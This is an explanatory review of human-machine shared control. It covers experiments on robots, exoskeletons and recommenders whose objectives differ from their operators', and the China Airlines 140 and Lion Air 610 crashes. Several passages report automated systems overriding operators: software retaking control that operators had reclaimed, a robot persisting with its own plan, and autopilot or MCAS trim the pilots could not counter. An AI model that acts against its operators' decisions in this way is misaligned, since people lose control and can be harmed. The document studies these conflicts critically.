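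Stronger software increased balancing time in both versions, as Babecki and Tanaka report in *Potential Benefits of Cooperative Shared Control*, a conference poster about the study. It also increased total time in the target area, even though that wasn't the software's objective.

Software with a different target from the operator's can help up to a certain strength and hinder beyond it. Near the upright position, gravity pushes the rod outwards and the software pushes it inwards, each in proportion to the rod's lean. If the two pushes cancel, the rod stays wherever the operator leaves it, which makes an off-centre target easier to hold. If the software pushes three times as hard as gravity, the operator has to hold the rod at that target against a net inward push twice as strong as gravity's.

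The measure itself may explain part of the rise, because a fallen rod spends no time in the target area. Suppose someone working alone keeps the rod up for 10 seconds, 5 of them in the target area. With the software, they keep it up for 40 seconds, 10 of them in the target area. The total time on target has doubled, which makes the software look helpful to the operator's own goal. But the share of balancing time spent on target has fallen from a half to a quarter, which makes the software look like a hindrance.

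Babecki and Tanaka also found that the operator and the software together kept the rod up for longer than the sum of their separate times. This can happen without any special teamwork. To keep the rod up, the combined correction for each degree of lean has to exceed gravity's push. If the operator and the software each supply 60 per cent of the correction needed, the rod soon falls with either one alone, but together they can hold it up indefinitely.

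The study concludes that the second goal did not interfere with balancing. The evidence is thin, because the two versions had samples of different sizes and twelve people may be too few to reveal a modest loss. It is also a student project, and the poster lists trends without their sizes. Still, it is a useful example of a partly different objective doing little visible harm, probably because both parties needed the rod to stay up before they could pursue any other goal.

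### The same path with a different division of work

Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, varied how much weight a robot's objective gave to the operator's effort, without changing the path. Thirty healthy young adults took part in three experiments. Each person wore a motorised wrist exoskeleton carrying a 1 kilogram load and bent the wrist up and down to keep a cursor on a moving line. The screen showed the next 1.5 seconds of the line, and the robot had the same line as its reference path.

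In this report's notation, the robot's cost over those 1.5 seconds was

J_A = ½ ∫ [30e² + 0.1ė² + (1.5 − λ)u_A² + (0.5 + λ)u_H²] dt

where e is the wrist's distance from the path, ė is its rate of change, and u_A and u_H are the robot's and the operator's torques. Here λ sets the price of effort and is not the machine's share in a blending formula. At λ = 0, the robot's own effort costs three times as much as the operator's. At 0.5 the two cost the same, and at 1 the operator's effort costs three times as much as the robot's. So the robot never ignores the operator's effort completely, even at the lowest setting.

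The software assumed that the operator was minimising a similar cost with unknown weights on error and a price of 1 on their own effort. A hundred times a second, it repeated the same routine:

1. It estimated the operator's torque from the movement of the wrist.
2. It adjusted the operator's assumed weights to fit the last quarter of a second.
3. It solved the game for the next 1.5 seconds, finding a Nash equilibrium between the robot's cost and the operator's assumed one.
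4. It applied the first torque from the robot's half of the solution.

The first experiment tested whether the estimated weights reflected how people were behaving. Ten people tracked the line actively for a minute and relaxed for a minute, in either order. When they were active, their estimated weight on position error rose to a plateau within about 15 seconds. When they relaxed, it dropped quickly to nearly zero.

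In the second experiment, twenty people alternated between working alone and working with the robot at λ = 0.5. With the robot, they used less torque and tracked more accurately. They kept contributing without being told to, although the robot could have done much of the work. The software's estimate of how much each person cared about accuracy was fairly stable for that person. Differences between people accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation in the plateaus, and changes from trial to trial within a person accounted for the rest.

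The same twenty people then worked with the robot at λ = 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, in random order. As λ rose, the robot's torque rose and the person's fell, with a clear difference between every pair of settings. Activity in the muscle that lifts the hand also fell. Position error did not differ reliably between any two settings. The two torques were most closely correlated at 0.5 and 0.7, where the person and the robot each did roughly half the work.

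Individual differences were also harder to detect at λ = 1. People who contributed more than average at one of the lower settings tended to do so at the others, but not at 1. Hafs and colleagues suggest that the robot had taken the lead and left people less room to act in their own way.

### How far the exoskeleton results support game theory

Hafs and colleagues consider their results compelling evidence that people control their movements in a "game theory like manner". The fall in torque is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Following a given path with a given load takes a fixed total torque. If the robot supplies more of it, a person who wants to stay on the path has to supply less, whether or not they understand the robot's strategy.

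The result also does not show that including the operator's effort in the robot's objective made the difference, because λ changes two weights at once. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the weight on the operator's effort triples and the weight on the robot's own effort falls to a third. The second change alone would have shifted some of the work to the robot. On the slider with a shared target, cutting the machine's weight on its own effort from 1.5 to 0.5 lowers the operator's push from 0.375 to 0.25, even if the machine's objective leaves out the operator.

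The term for the operator's effort does have an effect over time. In the model, the operator pushes partly in response to errors, so the robot can reduce the operator's effort by correcting errors sooner. Penalizing the operator's effort therefore acts much like penalizing errors more heavily. An experiment that held the penalty on the robot's effort constant and changed only the penalty on the operator's would show how much this adds.

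The estimated weight on position error also fell as λ rose. Like the weights Inga and colleagues fitted, this change could reflect what people expected of the machine rather than what they wanted. Hafs and colleagues' model allows for people responding to the robot's strategy, but it assumes they know it. The software also estimated people's torque indirectly, though the muscle recordings make it unlikely that the drop in effort was only a measurement error.

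The software always looks for weights that would make the operator's behaviour part of a Nash equilibrium, so finding some does not show that people play one. The accuracy of the model's torque predictions is a better test. They were typically off by about 0.3 newton-metres, mostly because the model underestimated how much people would push. That error is more than a quarter of the torque needed to hold the loaded exoskeleton level, which is about 1.1 newton-metres going by the weight and length in the paper. Hafs and colleagues attribute the underestimate to the natural imprecision of human movement, which the model leaves out. The model was good enough to run a helpful robot, but that does not show that it describes how people decide.

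### A robot that weighs safety and time differently

A robot and its operator may have the same goals but weigh them differently. Bhat, Lyons, Shi and Yang (2023) studied this in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, using a computer game in which a soldier searches 40 sites for gunmen. Before each search, a drone reports the chance of a threat. A recommender robot then advises the player either to send in an armoured robot first, which takes about 15 seconds, or to go in without it. A soldier who meets a gunman without the armoured robot loses 5 points of health.

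The player makes the final choice, so the recommender has influence but no direct control, unlike a motor on a steering wheel. Both parties want to save health and time. Each one's cost is

w × health lost + (1 − w) × time lost

where w is the weight on health. In a related simulation by the same team, an injury and a deployment each cost 10 units before weighting. With those numbers, a player with w = 0.8 should send in the armoured robot whenever the chance of a threat is above 25 per cent. A recommender with w = 0.5 has no reason to suggest it unless a threat is certain. The two would disagree at most of the dangerous sites although neither had misread the drone's report.

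Each player completed three missions with three recommenders. One assumed the player's weights were the same as its own. Another learned the player's weights and used them to predict the player's trust and choices, but still made recommendations according to its own weights. The third learned the player's weights and adopted them.

In the first experiment, with 30 people, all three recommenders started from weights estimated in an earlier study of similar players. In the second, with 24 different people, the recommenders started with no information about what players preferred. The table gives averages. Trust runs from 0 to 1, agreements are out of 40, and performance combines remaining health and time using the weights each player stated beforehand.

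| Starting weights | Recommender | Trust | Agreements | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From earlier players | Assumes the player's weights are its own | 0.73 | 36.0 | 36.9 | 61.5 |
| From earlier players | Learns the player's weights, keeps its own | 0.71 | 35.3 | 34.5 | 60.3 |
| From earlier players | Adopts the player's weights | 0.72 | 36.0 | 39.0 | 55.8 |
| No information | Assumes the player's weights are its own | 0.42 | 28.2 | 38.2 | 45.9 |
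| No information | Learns the player's weights, keeps its own | 0.45 | 28.7 | 39.8 | 49.1 |
| No information | Adopts the player's weights | 0.65 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 51.6 |

With no information at the start, adopting the player's weights clearly raised trust and agreement and lowered workload. Learning the weights without acting on them barely raised trust.

With good starting weights, matching made no detectable difference to trust, agreement, workload or performance. Most players cared more about health than time, and all three recommenders also gave health more weight, so there was little mismatch to remove. The result therefore doesn't show that a mismatch is harmless. Players were slightly less willing to rely on the adapting recommender than on the one that never learned. Bhat and Shi suggest that its adjustments made it less predictable, but with this many measures, one such difference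 could also be due to chance.

Designers may need only a good average when users are alike, as Ghys found for some drivers. All the players here were students at one university, so an average would probably work less well for a more varied group.

Performance did not differ reliably in either experiment. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), who describe the 24-person experiment again in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, suggest that players acted much the same whatever the recommender advised because the screen usually gave them enough information to decide for themselves. Bad advice lowered their trust and increased their effort, but they lost little health or time. The experiment may also have had too few people to show a reliable difference, since average performance rose by almost 6 points from the first recommender to the third and players varied widely.

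An earlier report, *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), found the same pattern of trust and agreement in twelve people. The researchers were still collecting data, so these twelve may be among the 24 and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### Trust can hide a disagreement

The adapting recommender learned from whether players followed its advice. In its model, a player follows advice with a probability equal to their trust, and otherwise decides for themselves. Suppose trust is 0.8 and the recommender suggests the armoured robot. A cautious player would choose it unprompted 90 per cent of the time, and a hasty one 10 per cent of the time. The cautious player then accepts the advice with probability 0.98 and the hasty one with probability 0.82, so an acceptance is weak evidence of which kind of player it is.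 A refusal is stronger evidence, because the hasty player is nine times as likely to refuse. As trust rises, the recommender gets fewer refusals to learn from, so a difference in priorities can go unnoticed for longer.

### When matching might not help

The simulation by Bhat and colleagues varied the danger of the mission and the weights both parties gave their objectives. When 70 per cent of sites held a threat, mismatched weights lowered trust sharply. When only 30 per cent did, trust often stayed high even with badly matched weights.

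Trust was also generally low when the simulated player and recommender were both extremely cautious, even though their objectives matched. This was because the recommender had to plan for possible threats, while the player judged its advice after seeing whether there was one. With a weight of 0.95 on health, sending in the armoured robot is worthwhile even if the chance of a threat is only 10 per cent. But nine out of ten such sites have no gunman, so the deployment looks like wasted time in hindsight and lowers the player's trust, even though the player's own weights called for it.

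Much of this follows from the simulation's rules. The simulated player gained trust when the advice turned out to be best by their own weights and lost it otherwise, so mismatched weights were almost bound to reduce trust where they changed the advice. The experiment with people had 23 threats in 40 sites, a fairly high level of risk. It supports the prediction for high risk but does not test the one for low risk.

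### A robot that misjudges attitudes to risk

Mason Smith and Wenlong Zhang studied a task that gave people less freedom than the search game, where the player could ignore the machine. Their short paper appeared in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). Each person played seven risky pursuit games with a robot. The researchers trained one version of the robot to work with cautious partners and another to work with risk-takers, then paired each version with people who either matched or didn't match its training.

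Among the 38 people in the analysis, teams earned less reward and completed fewer tasks when the robot's attitude to risk didn't match the person's. Their games took longer, and people rated the robot as less trustworthy, with trust declining over time. These teams took more risks when the person was cautious and fewer when the person was a risk-taker, so the robot moved the team away from the person's preference.

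It is less certain that this was a difference in objectives. The researchers couldn't choose people's attitudes to risk, so they created them by telling some people to expect a high chance of a large penalty and others a low chance of a small one. Someone who hears that a large penalty is likely will play safe even if they have nothing against risk. The manipulation therefore changed people's beliefs, so at least part of the conflict was only apparent, in the terms used here. The researchers also excluded eight people who did not behave as instructed, which makes the effect clearer but less representative.

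In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020), people stacked cups with a robot arm. One version of the robot modeled their attitude to risk and correctly predicted that they would choose a stable tower over a riskier one. The other did not, and it often interfered with them when it reached for cups. People finished sooner with the first version. The task was the same in both cases, so better prediction was enough to reduce the conflict.

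### Why some mismatches cost more than others

A mismatch in objectives seems to hurt performance less when the operator can override the machine. In the search game, players could reject advice by pressing a key, and their trust fell but their performance held up. In the pursuit games, the robot's moves affected the outcome directly, and both trust and the team's score fell. Experimenters who measure only performance could therefore miss a conflict that would lead people to stop using the machine, and those who measure only trust could overstate how much the conflict affects the task. The comparison is loose because the tasks also differ in many other ways.

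Unlike most differences in objectives, a difference in how much weight the person and the robot give to effort can make them more compatible. If the person dislikes lifting and the robot's objective puts little or no penalty on its own effort, both objectives favor having the robot do the work, which is why the exoskeleton experiment produced no obvious struggle. In stroke rehabilitation, though, a high λ could please the patient but defeat the purpose of the session, and the problem wouldn't show up in the tracking error or in how smoothly the torques combine.

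Researchers could use Hafs and colleagues' exoskeleton to study these kinds of mismatch in one experiment. With the same people and the same load, they could shift the robot's path by a few degrees while holding λ constant, then change λ while holding the path constant. Comparing torque, accuracy and trust across those conditions would show whether people mind a robot that aims for a different place more than one that leaves them too much of the work.

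## Experiments with robots that must guess the operator's goal

In most of the experiments described so far, a researcher chose the machine's target. In shared autonomy, the software has to infer the target from the operator's movements, as with the robot arm and the cups. Its objective is to help with whichever cup the user wants, so the system has no built-in conflict with the user, but if the software guesses wrong, the arm still works against them.

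### From movements to a goal

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, describe how such a guess can work:

1. The software lists the possible goals and gives each a starting probability.
2. For each goal, it calculates how much of a detour the operator's movements so far would be.
3. It updates the probabilities, so that goals requiring a long detour become less likely.
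4. It combines the operator's command with a movement towards the most likely goal.

In its simplest form, the update is

P(G | movements) ∝ P(G) e^(−D_G)

P(G) is the starting probability of goal G. D_G is the cost of the detour, which equals the cost of the movements so far plus the lowest possible cost of finishing, minus the cost of the best route from the start. The exponential reflects an assumption that people usually take low-cost routes but sometimes stray from them.

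Suppose one cup stands 80 centimetres straight ahead of the robot's gripper. Another stands 40 centimetres ahead and 30 to the right, so it is 50 centimetres away. Every 10 centimetres of travel adds a penalty of 1 unit, and the robot starts by giving each cup a probability of 0.5 of being the goal. The operator wants the far cup and pushes straight ahead.

| Distance moved straight ahead | Detour if the goal is the near cup | Detour if the goal is the far cup | Probability of near cup | Probability of far cup |
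|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 cm | 6 cm | 0 cm | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 40 cm | 20 cm | 0 cm | 0.12 | 0.88 |

After 40 centimetres, someone who wanted the near cup would still have 30 to go, for a total of 70 instead of 50. The extra 20 centimetres count as 2 units, so the near cup gets a weight of e^(−2), or 0.14, compared with 1 for the far cup. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probabilities in the last row.

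A cruder rule, choosing the cup nearest the gripper, would pick the wrong cup for the first 49 centimetres of the 80-centimetre reach in this example.

The fuller calculation can also go wrong. If a glass stands in front of the near cup, an operator who wants that cup may push straight ahead to get round the glass. Unless the cost function includes the glass, the software will still give the far cup a probability of 0.88. Relying on the operator's habits can also cause errors. If the operator has taken the near cup nine times out of ten, the software might reasonably start with a probability of 0.9 for that cup. If the operator wants the far cup this time and pushes 40 centimetres straight ahead, the near cup's probability is still 0.55.

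The software's next estimate depends on what it counts as evidence. Suppose it now has 80 per cent of the control and commands the arm to move right at 10 centimetres per second, while the operator keeps commanding it to move forward at the same speed. After two seconds the arm has moved 16 centimetres to the right and only 4 forward. If the software treats this movement as the operator's choice, the near cup's probability rises to 0.84, although the sideways movement came entirely from the software. If it counts only the operator's commands, the probability falls to 0.08.

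Dragan and Srinivasa's formula avoids this mistake by using the operator's inputs. Those inputs can still change once a person starts reacting to the robot. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), the journal version of their work, lists this loop between prediction and behaviour among the challenges for shared control.

### Timid and aggressive assistance

The robot blends its command with the operator's, and λ is again the machine's share. Dragan and Srinivasa call assistance timid if λ stays small even when the software is confident, and aggressive if λ is large even when the software is unsure. The difference matters most when the guess is wrong. In the two-cup example, the robot wrongly pushes right at 10 centimetres per second. The operator has to steer left to stop the sideways drift, at 2.5 centimetres per second if λ is 0.2 and at 40 centimetres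 per second if λ is 0.8.

Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the operator can move away from any point where the two commands cancel, except in cases such as a robot that adjusts its command and share to cancel whatever the operator does. Escaping may still take a lot of effort, and a real joystick may not be able to command 40 centimetres per second.

In one experiment, eight people controlled a robot arm by moving their bodies in front of a tracking system. The goal was always to grasp the farther of two objects, the case that the nearest-object rule handles worst. The study compared timid with aggressive assistance, correct with wrong predictions, and easy with hard tasks.

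*Assistive Teleoperation* reports that people preferred timid assistance when the prediction was wrong and aggressive assistance when the task was very hard to do by direct control. On easy tasks, some liked the slight gain in efficiency, while others wanted to stay in control of the robot, a preference that completion times alone would not have shown.

Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether people like autonomy. In one, users preferred to click on a goal and let the robot do the rest, and in another they preferred manual control. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the difference to the difficulty of the tasks, which is plausible, but their study had only eight participants, too few to confirm it.

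The journal version concludes that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is. The amount of time at stake also matters. Suppose aggressive help saves 2 seconds when the guess is right and loses 10 when it is wrong. Such help saves time on average only if the guess is right more than 83 per cent of the time, so in the two-cup example the robot should hold back until some point between 20 and 40 centimetres. If the task is so hard that correct help saves 20 seconds, the threshold falls to 33 per cent. This fits the preference for aggressive help on hard tasks, as long as the probabilities are accurate.

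A robot can also help before it knows the operator's goal. At the start of the two-cup task, both cups lie ahead, so a robot that averages the two directions, weighted by their probabilities, will push mostly forward, which helps with either cup. If the cups were on opposite sides, the average could point at the empty table between them.

Averaging doesn't help if the right goal is missing from the list. The operator may want a spoon when the list contains only cups. The probabilities still add up to 1, so the software will rate a cup as the most likely goal. Some designs therefore check how well the most likely goal explains the operator's movements, and give the operator full control if the fit is poor.

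### When the robot already knows the target

In *Using Fitts' Law to Benchmark Assisted Human-Robot Performance*, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) gave a robot arm the operator's next target, so it did not have to guess. Twenty-four people guided the arm round a ring of targets in a fixed order, with the robot's share of control set at 0, 0.4 or 0.8. The robot moved straight towards each target, faster than a human expert could. Both the robot's share of control and the difficulty of the targets affected performance, perceived workload and trust.

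These results provide little evidence about a robot that has the wrong target, because at the highest setting the operator could hardly have corrected it. The system blended positions, and the full travel of the operator's handle corresponded to about 24 centimetres of arm movement. With a share of only 0.2, the operator could shift the arm by less than 5 centimetres while the robot held its position. The targets in each reach were about 12 or 24 centimetres apart, so if the robot had gone to the wrong end of a reach, the operator could not have brought it back. Newer software may guess wrong less often, but a large share for the machine still leaves the operator little ability to correct a wrong guess.

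### A hole in the wrong place

Sometimes a task succeeds because the operator disagrees with the machine. In *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (Owan, Garbini and Devasia, 2015), a robot arm had to put a peg into a hole, a simplified version of drilling in aircraft manufacturing. The operator and the machine had the same goal, but the machine followed a fixed path to the hole's expected position, and the researchers introduced sideways errors of up to 30 millimetres. The operator held a motorised handle and could see the real hole through a camera once the arm was close.

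The machine's share depended on how close the peg was to the expected surface:

λ = ½[1 + erf(d / (σ√2))]

Here d is the distance to that surface and σ, set at 10 millimetres, is the typical error in the hole's position. The function erf comes from the normal distribution and rises from 0 towards 1 as d grows. The machine has almost all the control far from the surface, but its share falls to 84 per cent at 10 millimetres and 50 per cent at the surface.

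One of Dragan and Srinivasa's suggested rules does the reverse, increasing the robot's confidence as it nears the goal. The two rules suit different kinds of uncertainty. When a robot must choose between cups, its confidence in the choice usually rises as the arm approaches one of them. For the drilling robot, the target hole was known but its exact position was not, and the position error mattered only at the end.

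The handle also pulled the operator towards the machine's path. This pull weakened as the machine's share of control fell, so the operator could feel the software's level of confidence in its path. In a typical run with the hole 20 millimetres out of place, the operator followed the machine's path until the camera showed the error after about 4.2 seconds. The operator then pushed against the guidance and got the peg into the hole at 5.4 seconds.

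The machine alone failed more than half the time when the hole was more than 6 millimetres from its expected position. With the operator's help, it succeeded every time, even at 30 millimetres, the largest error tested. The average time rose from 4.52 to 5.79 seconds, a delay worth accepting if it prevents a hole from being drilled in the wrong part of an aircraft. The operator's corrections opposed the machine, but their objectives did not conflict, since both were trying to put the peg in the same hole.

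One person who already knew the system did all 70 shared runs. A beginner might have found the corrections harder. When the machine's share is 50 per cent, moving the peg 30 millimetres away from the machine's path means commanding a position 60 millimetres away. The operator also did no runs without the machine, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the success was due to sharing.

Near the surface, control flickered rapidly between the operator and the machine when their target positions were very different. Each movement of the arm changed its distance from the surface, which changed the machine's share of control and moved the arm again. Owan and colleagues stopped this with a filter that smoothed changes in the share over 0.08 seconds.

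They also propose a formula for several independent types of failure, which sets the machine's share of control at 1 minus the product of the failure probabilities. That product is the chance that every failure happens at once. With two possible failures at 50 per cent each, the machine would get 75 per cent of the control, although the chance that neither happens is only 25 per cent. The peg experiment had one type of failure, so the mistake doesn't affect its results.

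### Following the robot's route

An operator and a robot may end up on the same path because the operator has given in. In *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency*, Abou Allaban, Dimitrov and Padır (2018) had fourteen people drive a robot through a construction area and a laboratory. The robot had a defective motion sensor and a weak wireless connection that delayed commands by 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Its software was given the goal but planned its own route.

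Most drivers roughly followed the software's preferred route. Abou Allaban and colleagues think this was because drivers felt resistance when they tried another one. If a driver persisted, the software recalculated its route from the new position and stopped resisting. Sometimes drivers knew that the suggested route was wrong.

The machine's share of control also grew near the goal, so the software resisted people when they tried to correct the robot's heading at the end. (In the paper's equations the operator's share grows instead, but the paper's description and the resistance people felt both fit a growing share for the machine.) Owan and colleagues' machine gave up some of its control near the goal, which was just as justified for a robot with faulty position readings.

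Every participant reached the goal without a collision, and completion times did not differ detectably from those for manual driving. On a scale of 1 to 10, participants rated their feeling of control at 6.6 on average and their frustration at 4.4. The paper describes them as frustrated, but the average is below the middle of the scale and answers varied widely. A fairer description may be that the assistance annoyed some people and helped others.

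### Fighting over control

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, studied a conflict over who should drive. Twelve people sent a robot through a university building in a mock disaster search. They had to identify toy meerkats (living victims), teddy bears (dead victims) and hazard signs. They also had to sketch their findings on a floor plan, which took their attention off the robot.

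The robot drove either manually or autonomously, so this was traded control. In one condition, only the operator could switch between the two modes. In another, software could switch as well, and did so when the robot made much less progress towards its goal than an ideal planner would have.

| Condition | Time (s) | Workload | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving only | 366 | 38.9 | None possible |
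| Operator can switch | 328 | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Operator and software can switch | 350 | 29.9 | 15.1 |

People finished significantly faster when they could switch modes themselves than when they had to drive manually throughout. When the software could also switch modes, the average time was between the other two and didn't differ significantly from either. So the experiment doesn't show that letting the software switch modes slowed people down.

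Some operators left the planned route to get a better look at a hazard sign, and others struggled to squeeze past a box that wasn't on the map. The software detected slow progress or a departure from the route and switched to autonomous driving. The operators hadn't finished what they were doing, so they switched back. They generally trusted the software but sometimes found it intrusive.

The number of switches fits this account. The software made 3.4 of the 15.1 switches and the operators made the other 11.7. That is 2.6 more than operators made when only they could switch, as if they had reversed most of the software's decisions. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer. Chiou and colleagues point out that the conflict may have wasted time, or the software may have stepped in more often when operators were already struggling.

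Chiou and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to different ideas of ideal performance. Some of it arose because the software inferred the wrong goal. For example, an operator who had set the centre of a room as the goal might then decide to drive up to a sign instead. Telling the software about the new goal would have helped in that case. It might not have helped an operator who took a wide turn to improve the lighting on the sign, because the software measured progress along an efficient route and did not account for a better view.

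A single measure of progress also can't show why progress has stopped. Autonomous driving would help if the operator has left the robot idle to draw on the floor plan, but it could cause a collision if the operator is reversing the robot out of a corner where it got stuck. Chiou and colleagues had written a rule that recognised reversing, but they had no rule for exploring. Displaying the reason for each switch might have reduced the conflict, but it wouldn't have improved the software's reasons for switching.

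In an earlier experiment with a simulated robot, the same software had improved navigation and lowered workload compared with letting only the operator switch. That task gave people fewer chances to pursue anything except the planned route. Eight of the twelve people in the real building had taken part in the earlier experiment, so unfamiliarity with the system is unlikely to explain the difference.

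Chiou and colleagues compare their result with Dragan and Srinivasa's finding that when assistance is aggressive and wrong, operators perform worse and like the assistance less. With blended control, the operator has to keep pushing against such assistance. In the search task, operators could take back full control, but the software could then take it from them again.

### A robot that has a better plan

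All these systems try to serve the operator's goal, but operators sometimes choose poorly, for example by picking up a bottle with an unstable grip or stacking a heavy box on a fragile one. Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, designed a robot that tries to guide the person towards a more effective strategy, sometimes against the person's preference, without losing their trust. The robot uses a limited stretch of recent interaction to estimate how willing the person is to adapt. It can then persist if the person is likely to change strategy and give way otherwise.

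As a simplified example, suppose the robot's strategy is worth 4 points more than the person's, and each round of disagreement subtracts 1 point for lost time and trust. An adaptable person switches to the robot's strategy with probability 0.8 each round, and a stubborn person with probability 0.1. The robot initially assigns equal probability to the two types. The chance of a switch is therefore 0.45, so insisting for one round gains an expected 1.8 points and loses 1.

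If the person doesn't switch after the robot has insisted once, the probability that they are adaptable falls from 0.5 to 0.18. The chance that they will switch in the next round is then 0.23, worth only 0.9 points, so the robot should give way.

This policy accepts disagreement in exchange for a better result, unlike designs that simply try to minimise conflict. It also depends on the robot being right about which strategy is better. If the robot is wrong, insisting for one round moves 80 per cent of adaptable people to the worse strategy, but only 10 per cent of stubborn people. Those who cooperate most readily therefore lose the most, and they may go on trusting the robot if they never see how their own plan would have turned out.

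## Accidents, surveys and observation of systems in use

In the experiments, researchers usually knew the controller's objective and could tell the operator which objective to pursue. After an accident, investigators have to infer both objectives from recordings and software. Because they start from a flight that ended badly, their report can't show how often the same conflict ends harmlessly. But it can show trained people and a powerful machine working against each other with lives at stake, which would not be allowed in a laboratory.

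### Landing and climbing at once

On the evening of 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140 was flying an Airbus A300 by hand towards Nagoya in Japan. At about 1,070 feet, he accidentally triggered the go lever, which sits just below the knob of the thrust lever and starts a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. The thrust rose and the aircraft levelled off. The captain told him to "disengage it" and return to the normal descent path. This account follows the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

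Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. It isn't clear from the recordings which pilot did it. The crew may have hoped that the autopilots would return the aircraft to its descent path, but the go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots steered for a climb while the first officer kept pushing the control wheel forward to descend.

The first officer's push moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane, while the autopilot moved the whole tailplane, or stabiliser, which has about three times the elevators' area. Over about 18 seconds the autopilot turned the stabiliser from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees in the nose-up direction, close to the limit. At first the elevators cancelled the effect and the aircraft began to descend, so pushing harder must have seemed to work.

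Switching off the machine in the game-theory examples would remove its push on the slider at once, but the autopilot on Flight 140 still affected the aircraft after the first officer disconnected it at about 700 feet. The stabiliser stayed at 12.3 degrees, and two seconds after the disconnection he told the captain that he still couldn't push the nose down. Then a separate automatic function, which guards against stalling (a loss of lift when the wing meets the air too steeply), increased the thrust. With the stabiliser in that position, the extra thrust forced the nose up further.

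The captain took over, apparently still hoping to land, then decided to go around. This gave the crew the same objective as the go-around mode for the first time since the lever moved, but it was too late to help. As the captain applied full thrust, the nose rose past 40 degrees, and the aircraft slowed, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

The captain knew that the aircraft was in go-around mode, because the display showed it and he warned the first officer about it twice. To leave that mode, a pilot had to select both a new vertical mode and a new lateral mode. The investigators think the crew only pressed the button for landing mode, which was not enough. The captain may not have realised that the autopilots were on, or he may have believed, perhaps from his experience on Boeing 747s, that a pilot could safely overpower them. The A300 also let pilots assist the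 autopilot by pressing on the wheel while the autopilot captured the descent path, which could have encouraged the same belief.

The pilots had few cues in the cockpit that the stabiliser was moving. The trim indicators and the turning trim wheels were beside the centre pedestal, outside the pilots' normal view, and the cockpit was dark. Airbus had designed a sound to warn of stabiliser movement in both manual and automatic flight. The British regulator asked for it to sound less during automatic landings, and Airbus disabled it whenever the autopilot was in command.

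This was a conflict of objectives. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission describes the design as allowing "two control inputs for two different objectives" at the same time. The autopilot's computers were working as designed, so a better sensor would not have stopped it from climbing. The crew's mistakes started and prolonged the conflict, but the targets themselves were opposed. The aircraft got into trouble because it followed neither plan. Either one alone would probably have been safe, since the weather was good, the aircraft had no relevant fault and a go-around is a routine manoeuvre.

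The division of authority made this worse. In most modes, pushing on the wheel with more than 15 kilograms-force would have disconnected the autopilot. Airbus had excluded go-around mode and the last part of an automatic landing. In both cases, the pilot could take control of the elevators but not the stabiliser. In incidents in 1989 and 1991, crews and autopilots had worked against each other after a switch to go-around mode. Airbus then issued a modification that extended the disconnection to go-arounds above 400 feet, but classed it as recommended, not mandatory. China Airlines planned to install it when the flight computers next needed repair, and none needed repair in the ten months before the crash. The investigators believe that the modification would have kept the aircraft out of the dangerous condition.

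Those incidents, and a similar one in 1985, also show that the conflict did not always end in a crash. They don't show how common it was, because crews who noticed the problem early may have had nothing to report.

### A false reading and a hidden controller

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents also involved an automated system that moved the stabiliser against the pilots. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) lowers the nose when its sensor data indicate that the aircraft is close to a stall. Those data were false on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), traces the false data to a faulty sensor for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. No other sensor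 supplied MCAS. At one point the left sensor recorded 18 degrees nose up and the right one 3 degrees nose down.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) shows how authority passed back and forth between the captain and MCAS. MCAS stopped when the captain used his electric trim switch to raise the nose, and it usually started again about five seconds after he released the switch. It activated 21 times in a little over five minutes, and the crew countered every activation with nose-up trim. The captain was able to offset MCAS only by repeating this correction. The recorded durations add up to about a minute and a half of nose-down trim and about two minutes of nose-up trim.

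The captain then handed control to the first officer, who had been reading checklists and talking to air traffic control. Over the next minute, the first officer applied about 10 seconds of nose-up trim against more than 23 seconds of nose-down trim. He may not have realised how much the captain had been trimming. He also pulled on the control column with up to 93 pounds (about 410 newtons) of force, but the aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. MCAS activated for the last time two seconds after the ground-proximity system began sounding "terrain".

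The crew could see many symptoms of the fault but could not identify its cause. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' displays gave different speeds and altitudes, such as 790 feet on one side and 1,040 on the other. The captain called for the checklist on unreliable airspeed. The first officer took about a minute to find it, then spent several minutes working through it while MCAS kept activating. The Independent reports that neither the manuals nor the pilots' training covered MCAS. The day before, the same aircraft had developed the same problem with a different crew, and a third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped to resolve it. Since the aircraft and the fault were the same, the presence of an extra person with time to think may explain the different outcome.

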